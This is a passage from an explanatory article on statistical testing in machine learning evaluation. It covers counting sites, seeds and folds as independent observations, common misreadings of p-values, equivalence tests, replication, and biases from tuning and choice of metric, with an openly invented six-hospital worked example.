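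The remedy is to average the results across seeds at each site before testing, as the study of language models on 24 data sets did. The repeated runs are still useful because they reduce the noise in each site's difference and show whether the training method is better or one run did well by chance. A test across seeds can show this for a fixed data set, but it gives no information about new sites.

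*Inclusive Federated Learning Through Compliance-Weighted Noise Allocation in Healthcare AI* (Parampottupadam, Coşğun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a federation should admit institutions with weaker data-protection practices. The study simulated 16 institutions by splitting a public set of 780 breast images, and compared five strategies for combining the institutions' models, with five seeds each. Admitting the 12 weaker institutions raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average. A Wilcoxon test over all 25 strategy-by-seed pairs gave p = 0.107. Parampottupadam and colleagues describe the pooled test as "a coarse directional summary" that supports no claim about any single strategy.

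Their caution is justified, but 25 still overstates the number of independent observations. The published differences suggest that the strategies shared the same five seeds. One seed produced gains of 16 to 17 points under three strategies, while another produced losses under four of the five. Averaging over strategies gives one difference per seed (−3.8, +4.8, +4.1, +10.1 and −1.3), and a signed-rank test on these gives p = 0.31. The study had no real sites, so even this result describes repeated splits of one data set.

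Settings, like seeds, can be miscounted as independent observations. Daga and Ramu pooled all 77 pairs from their comparison of anonymisation methods, which covered 11 privacy settings on each of seven data sets. Their preferred method won 71 and tied six, and they reported p < 10⁻⁶. But the 11 results for each data set come from the same records, and the researchers chose the settings rather than sampling them. Treating each data set as one observation gives p = 2/2⁷ = 0.016, because the average gain is positive on all seven. The conclusion still holds, but the evidence is much weaker than the pooled p-value suggests.

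A third example, *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (Xu, Konz and colleagues, 2026), presents a model that predicts how intensive-care patients' vital signs respond to drugs. The researchers divided patients into slices, such as age bands, then trained on one slice and tested on each of the others. Five age bands give 20 train-test pairs, but only five training groups and five test groups. Across 56 pairs from all kinds of slices, the new model had a lower error than the closest competing model in 48, and a one-sided Wilcoxon test gave p < 10⁻⁶.

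Xu and colleagues call this p-value approximate because the pairs share training data. Their primary test is a bootstrap that resamples patients, which keeps all the measurements from one patient's stay together. Five of its nine intervals for the advantage contain zero, including those for all four cohorts outside the main one. They therefore claim a consistent ordering rather than a win on any individual cohort.

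The patient-level bootstrap is the better of their two tests, but it treats the cohorts as fixed. The new model had the lower error in all five cohorts on the one comparison they share, so a two-sided signed-rank test across cohorts would give p = 0.0625. Even this may overstate the evidence, because the five cohorts come from only three databases.

### Cross-validation folds

In five-fold cross-validation, researchers split the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until each part has served as the test set. This gives five scores per model. The five differences between the model and the baseline are not independent, because the training sets overlap even though the test sets don't, so a paired test on them violates the test's assumption of independence.

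Barmperis, Menegaki and colleagues (2026) chose not to run such a test in *Organ Segmentation with Machine Learning Models*, which compared ten models that outline abdominal organs on 300 CT scans. Any two folds shared 180 of their 240 training scans, so the fold results were not independent. Pooling the 300 scans would not solve the problem, because the results came from five different trained versions of each model and the test would mix five separate comparisons.

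Correlated folds distort a paired t-test in two ways. If the five differences have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the variance of their mean is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 times what it would be for independent folds. The correlation also makes the five values more alike, so their observed variance averages only 0.8 of the true variance. The t statistic is therefore √(1.8 / 0.8) = 1.5 times too large, and a test at the 0.05 level rejects a true null hypothesis about 14% of the time. An analyst can't correct for this from the data, because the correlation can't be estimated from five folds.

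Barmperis and colleagues combined the five trained versions of each model into one, froze the models and tested them on 100 scans from another collection. Each scan then gave a paired difference between two fixed models. The top two models differed by a median of 0.05 points on a 100-point overlap score, with p = 0.11.

This solves the problem of overlapping training sets, but the unit is now the scan, and the test does not account for the scans coming from many institutions. An automated tool derived from the same family of models as the top two produced the reference outlines. This may have favoured those two models, and changing the unit would not remove that bias.

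A fold can also be a whole institution. *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida, 2026) compares two methods of federated training on heart-disease data from five institutions, holding out one at a time. A paired t-test on the F1 scores from the five folds, with four degrees of freedom, gave t = 8.42 and p = 0.001. This design is better than repeating runs with different seeds, because each fold has new patients from a new place.

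Tertulino and colleagues call each fold an "independent performance measurement", but the training data make that doubtful. One institution, Framingham, supplied 4,238 of the 5,158 records. It made up 84% to 87% of the training records in the four folds that trained on it, so four of the five models learned mostly from the same people. Tertulino and colleagues do warn that five folds give little statistical power, and they advise readers to consider the effect sizes too.

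The paper also reports a 95% interval of 78.3% to 80.1% for the new method's F1 score. The authors explain that it reflects how much the final model changes when a different institution is left out of training. It does not show how much performance differs between institutions. The final model's F1 ranged from 77.1% to 82.5% across the five institutions, and three of the scores were outside the interval. Treating the five scores as a sample gives a t interval of 77.0% to 82.4%, three times as wide. Even this may be optimistic for a sixth institution, because the final model had trained on patients from all five.

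## What a p-value across sites does and does not show

A study that counts each hospital once and keeps its training data separate from its test data can still mislead people, because readers often take a small p-value to mean more than it does. If hospital E had gained 0.004 instead of losing 0.004, all six invented hospitals would show gains, and the two-sided signed-rank p-value would be 0.031 instead of 0.0625. Many readers would then conclude, without support from the p-value, that the gain is large, that the null hypothesis is at most 5% likely, that the new model is better everywhere, or that a second study would agree.

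Misreadings like these led the American Statistical Association to publish its first position on a specific matter of statistical practice, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). One of its six principles is that a small p-value can count against the null hypothesis or against the other assumptions of the calculation. In a comparison across sites, one of those assumptions is that the sites are independent.

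### Whether the gain is large

If the new model gained 0.001 in AUC at each of six hospitals, the signed-rank p-value would be 0.031. The p-value would be the same if the gain were 0.1 at each, because the test uses only the signs and ranks of the gains. A gain of 0.001 means one more correctly ranked pair of patients per thousand, and a gain of 0.1 means a hundred more.

The association's statement warns that statistical significance does not measure the size or importance of an effect, but many people think it does. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* covers a survey in which about a third of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students thought that statistical significance guarantees clinical significance. In another survey it covers, students who knew only that a result was significant guessed that the effect was large.

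With few sites, significant results also tend to exaggerate the gain. Suppose the true differences are normally distributed with mean 0.010 and standard deviation 0.020. A six-site study reaches p = 0.031 in the new model's favour only if all six differences are positive, which happens about 11% of the time. The average gain in those studies is 0.020, twice the true value, so anyone who reads only the significant studies will overestimate the gain.

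### The probability that the null hypothesis is true

The p-value is a probability calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Calculating that probability also requires knowing how likely the result would be if the model had a real advantage over the baseline, and how plausible such an advantage was before the study.

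Suppose that a real advantage would give the new model an 80% chance of a gain at each site. Six gains out of six would then have a probability of 0.8⁶ = 26%, compared with 1/64 = 1.6% if the models were equivalent. Bayes' rule gives the following results:

| Chance of a real advantage before the study | Chance that the models are equivalent after six gains |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 0.7% |

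The p-value is 0.031 in every row, but a reader who thinks most proposed models are no better than their baselines should still have serious doubts after six gains out of six. The percentages also depend on the size of the assumed advantage. If a real advantage meant only a 65% chance of a gain at each site, the 6% in the middle row would be 17%.

Training doesn't prevent this misreading. In one survey in the review, respondents saw a significant result, several wrong interpretations of it, and the option "none of these". Only 13% chose that option, which was the correct answer. In another survey, statisticians and epidemiologists answered two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability, and only about one in eight got both right.

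### Wins at every site and at the next one

With six sites, a two-sided signed-rank test is significant at the 0.05 level only if all the observed differences have the same sign. With more sites, the test can be significant even if the new model loses at some of them, such as three of ten or 12 of 25, provided those losses are the smallest differences in absolute value.

A model may also score higher than the baseline at a hospital where it is actually worse. If the standard error of the difference there is 0.015, a model that is truly 0.005 worse will score higher in 37% of studies.

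The p-value is even less informative about a hospital outside the study. With E's loss changed to a gain, and the same standard error at each hospital, the 95% prediction interval for the true advantage at a seventh hospital runs from −0.015 to 0.059. Adding sites to the study doesn't rule out a loss at a new hospital. Suppose the true advantage varies between hospitals with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A study of 100 hospitals with negligible sampling error would typically give a p-value below 0.00001, yet the new model would do worse than the baseline at 31% of new hospitals.

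### Whether the result would replicate

*Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments* (Berrar, 2024) calculates how often a significant difference between two classifiers over many data sets would be significant again, in the same direction, with fresh data. In one example, a classifier wins on 29 of 44 data sets, and the sign test gives p = 0.0488. If the true win rate equals the observed one, the chance of a second significant result is 57%. Allowing for uncertainty in the win rate, that chance could be anywhere from 2.5% to 99%.

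Berrar checked the calculations on 21,000 simulated experiments, each comparing two classifiers on 20 synthetic data sets. Results with signed-rank p-values just below 0.05 replicated about half the time, and a 95% chance of replication required a p-value of about 0.003. Each repetition drew new cases from the same 20 sources. This is like testing new patients at the same hospitals, so the simulation doesn't cover replication at different hospitals.

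The simpler formulas for replication probability give little guidance with six sites, because their answers can differ widely and the data can't show which is closer to the truth. After six wins out of six, the formula that treats the observed win rate as the true one gives a replication probability of 100%. A Bayesian version with a uniform prior estimates the win rate as 7/8 and gives 45%.

Replication rates estimated from published research are lower. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated the distribution of true effects in experimental economics, psychology and experimental social science, then used it to calculate the chance that a repeat study of the same size would be significant. A finding with p = 0.05 had a 10% to 25% chance, depending on the field. In experimental economics, an 80% chance required a p-value below 0.00006.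 Their forecasts matched the results of replication projects well and had smaller errors than prediction markets.

These chances are lower than Berrar's mainly because Berrar treats the observed effect as the true effect, and just-significant effects are usually overestimates. None of the three fields involves comparing machine learning models, so the percentages may not apply to such comparisons, but the six-site calculation shows that the overestimation does.

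A failed replication doesn't mean that the first finding was false. Vu and Faridani estimate that when an economics experiment has p = 0.05, the true effect has a 16% chance of being close to zero. A successful replication lowers this chance to 2%, but a failed one raises it to only 21%, because small studies often miss real effects.

van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism*, reach a similar conclusion from a large database of results in medicine, economics, psychology and other fields. After adjusting for publication bias, they found that significance alone doesn't make a successful replication likely, but does make it likely that the observed direction is correct. This is roughly what a significant test across well-chosen sites can offer: reasonable evidence that the average advantage is positive, and little about its size.

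### When p is above 0.05

The original six hospitals give p = 0.0625, which a paper might report as "no difference between the models". According to Wasserstein and Lazar, a fairly large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, because many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. The 95% interval for the mean gain, −0.001 to 0.042, includes zero, but most of its values are gains a hospital would want.

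How researchers present a result affects how readers interpret it. In a study of Australian students covered by the review, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw the test, compared with 13% when they saw confidence intervals.

Martínez Cegarra, Zapata Pérez and Martínez-Alajarín (2026) compared three models on 15 test patients in *Automatic Segmentation of Ischaemic Stroke Lesions Using Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks*. The best model had an average Dice overlap score of 0.224 and the worst 0.163, and paired tests found no significant differences. The researchers warn that the ranking describes only their data, but they also write that the convolutional models "retained an empirical advantage". That was true of these 15 patients, but the tests can't show whether it would hold for others, or whether the models perform equally well.

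Showing that two models are practically the same takes a different test. The usual one is the two one-sided tests procedure, which Schuirmann and Westlake proposed and which is common in comparisons of drug formulations, according to *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, and Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend it for general research. For the six hospitals, it works as follows:

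1. Before seeing the scores, choose a margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter. For AUC, take 0.01, the same limit as in the region of practical equivalence.
2. Test the hypothesis that the new model's mean difference is −0.01 or lower: t = (0.0207 + 0.01) / 0.0083 = 3.7, and the one-sided p-value is 0.007.
3. Test the hypothesis that the mean difference is +0.01 or higher: t = (0.0207 − 0.01) / 0.0083 = 1.3, and the one-sided p-value, which counts low values of t, is 0.87.
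4. Call the models equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05.

The results from the six hospitals fail the test against +0.01, so they don't show equivalence. They do show that the new model is unlikely to be more than 0.01 worse on average. That would be useful if the new model were cheaper and a hospital only wanted to avoid a serious loss in performance.

The same decision comes from a 90% confidence interval. The models are equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The level is 90% because each of the two tests uses 5% in one tail. The table applies both kinds of test to four sets of six differences, with a margin of ±0.01:

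| Differences at the six hospitals | 95% interval | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original six | −0.001 to 0.042 | 0.004 to 0.037 | No | No |
| The original six, with E at +0.004 | 0.003 to 0.041 | 0.007 to 0.037 | Yes | No |
| 0.003, −0.002, 0.004, −0.001, 0.002, 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.004 | −0.001 to 0.003 | No | Yes |
| 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0008, 0.0012, 0.0010 | 0.0006 to 0.0014 | 0.0007 to 0.0013 | Yes | Yes |

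The original six differences are inconclusive about whether the effect is real and whether it is large enough to matter. The differences in the last row are probably real but too small to matter.

The choice of margin can seem arbitrary. Tomek and colleagues accept that researchers will choose differently and ask them to state and justify their choice, for example by naming the smallest gain that would change clinical practice. Researchers must set the margin before seeing the data, because afterwards they can always pick one wide enough to conclude equivalence. For the six hospitals, any margin above about 0.037 would lead to that conclusion.

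A study with few sites can rarely show that two models are equivalent. If the per-site differences between the models have a standard deviation of 0.02, a typical 90% interval from six sites extends 0.016 on each side of the mean, which is too wide to fit inside a margin of ±0.01. Even if the two models were truly equal on average, a study would need about 36 sites for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that margin.

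A model can also be equivalent to the baseline on average without being equivalent at each site. If a model gains 0.05 at half of all hospitals and loses 0.05 at the other half, a study of 300 hospitals would probably find it equivalent to the baseline, even though the choice of model would matter at every hospital.

### Errors that no test corrects

Every calculation so far assumes that the six differences fairly reflect how the two models perform. If the study's design favours the new model, the test cannot distinguish that bias from a real advantage, and adding sites will only make the p-value smaller.

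Choosing sites for convenience can introduce such a bias, because a complicated model may work best at well-equipped hospitals. Leaving out sites after seeing their results is worse. Suppose researchers score two equivalent models at 12 hospitals and report only the six with the best results for the new model. There is a 61% chance that at least six hospitals show gains, in which case the researchers can report six gains out of six and p = 0.031.

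Tuning a model on the test sites has a similar effect. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of a rare class by interpolating between real ones. In 35 of the 71 studies whose evaluations it examined, the researchers chose the settings of their own method, or the amount of resampling, using results on the evaluation data. The share rose from 36% of studies before 2010 to 54% since 2021.

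If a researcher tries 20 versions of a model at six sites, and every version is equivalent to the baseline, there is a 27% chance that at least one scores higher than the baseline at all six. This assumes the versions' results are independent. Versions of the same model usually produce similar scores, so the real chance is lower, but still well above the 1.6% for a single version. The p-value of the winning version doesn't take the other 19 into account.

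An under-tuned baseline is harder to notice, because the new model's advantage over it is real. One SMOTE variant was chosen from 294 configurations, compared with two for plain SMOTE. A test across sites can correctly find that the tuned method beats the untuned one without showing that the new method is better. Berrar cites earlier work in which new methods were often no better than established ones after a more thorough search of the settings. The remedy is to tune both models with equal effort, on data from outside the test sites.

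The choice of metric can also decide which model wins. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling in 636 combinations of data set and learning algorithm:

| Metric | Combinations in which SMOTE won |
|---|---|
| G-mean (combines the accuracy on each of the two classes) | 83.5% |
| F1 score | 61.8% |
| AUC | 49.7% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 34.3% |

Resampling mostly moves the threshold at which a classifier predicts the rare class. This raises G-mean but not AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A paper that reported only G-mean would make SMOTE look very successful, and one that reported only the precision–recall measure would make it look harmful. In their statement, Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose every analysis they ran, because a p-value selected for being small is essentially uninterpretable.

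### How often published claims have support

Christodoulou and colleagues found that few medical imaging papers run a significance test. They also estimated the probability that each paper's second-ranked method was really as good as its top one, which they called the probability of a false claim. It was above 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% of classification papers and 25% of segmentation papers.

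These shares come from the 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers that reported enough detail. They seldom reported how often both models were right on the same image, so Christodoulou and colleagues had to assume a value. For classification, they used 67% of images, the median from their own experiments with five model designs on 12 tasks.

This assumption can overstate the probability of a false claim when the models are accurate. Suppose the two models have accuracies of 85% and 84% on 500 images. Both must then be right on at least 69% of the images, so the method raises the assumed 67% to 69%. This would mean that the two models never misclassify the same image, which is implausible because some images are hard for any model. The resulting probability of a false claim is about 34%. If both models were right on 83% of the images, the upper quartile in the same experiments, the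 probability would be about 10%.

Both figures are above 5%, and Christodoulou and colleagues found that their conclusions held when they used the quartiles instead of the median. So the general finding is fairly robust, but the probability for any one paper is not. The 86% also includes papers with only a 6% probability of a false claim, whose claims are probably true. The method measures only the uncertainty from a limited number of images, so it can't show whether a gain would hold at another hospital.

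Oh (2026), in *Position*, used ten public leaderboards, covering language, vision, speech, tabular data and other areas, to check whether models with higher average scores were better in other ways. In about 1,700 pairs of top models, the model with the better average failed a check if any of these was true:

- its mean advantage was 0.2 standard deviations of the differences or less (d_z);
- it won on 60% of the data sets or fewer;
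- removing 20% of the data sets or fewer could reverse the ranking.

The better model failed at least one check in 39% to 75% of pairs, depending on the leaderboard. Using more of the 57 subjects didn't reduce the failure rate on the leaderboard where Oh tested this.

The thresholds are conventions, as Oh acknowledges, and a model can fail on any of three. Varying one threshold at a time on that leaderboard never brought the failure rate below 30%. The ten leaderboards also overlap. Three are parts of one tabular collection, and two score the same forecasts with different error measures. Changing only the error measure moved the failure rate from 62% to 75%.

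The same data show why a non-significant result is weak evidence of equivalence. On a speech leaderboard with eight data sets and a video leaderboard with 16, the average d_z was 0.40. The signed-rank test gave p < 0.05 for 9% of pairs on the speech leaderboard and 36% on the video leaderboard.

The six invented hospitals would pass all three of Oh's checks. Their d_z is 1.02, the new model wins at 83% of sites, and the ranking would reverse only if five of the six hospitals were removed. Yet the signed-rank test isn't significant. The checks measure how consistent the results were at the sites studied, but unlike the sign test, which gives p = 0.22 for five wins out of six, they don't account for chance.

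In the SMOTE literature, the share of studies without a significance test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. Of the 71 studies, 26 used the signed-rank test and 25 the Friedman test. But 19 ran only pairwise tests and did not correct for multiple comparisons, although they compared the new method with a median of six competitors. With six independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%.

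Intharah and colleagues picked 71 influential papers rather than a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for less prominent work. They also used AI agents, with checks, to extract the details. Still, the findings show why a test is not enough, because over the same period researchers ran more statistical tests and more often chose settings on the evaluation data.

Checklists for authors could help with some of this. However, in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) sorted four decades of criticism of evaluation in language processing into 22 concerns, including test-set reuse and uncorrected comparisons, and found that institutional checklists fail to cover many of them.

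### A reporting paragraph for the six hospitals

A paper on the six hospitals could report its result in one paragraph, as in the example below. The scores and the details of recruitment and tuning are invented. The example includes those details because readers could not work them out from the numbers.

> Six hospitals that already collected the necessary data scored both models on the same patients. Both models had been tuned with the same budget on patients from other hospitals, and AUC was fixed in advance as the only primary metric. The new model had the higher AUC at five of the six hospitals, with differences (new model minus baseline) of +0.021, +0.035, +0.006, +0.014, −0.004 and +0.052 at hospitals A to F. The mean difference was 0.021 (95% t interval −0.001 to 0.042), and the standard deviation of the differences was 0.020. The exact two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p =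 0.0625. Cohen's d_z, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, was 1.02 (95% interval −0.02 to 2.00). With a standard error of 0.015 at each hospital, the 95% prediction interval for the true difference at a new hospital was −0.024 to 0.065. The data suggest an average gain at similar hospitals but do not establish one, and they do not show that the models are equivalent within ±0.01. A new hospital could see a loss and should test both models on its own patients before switching.
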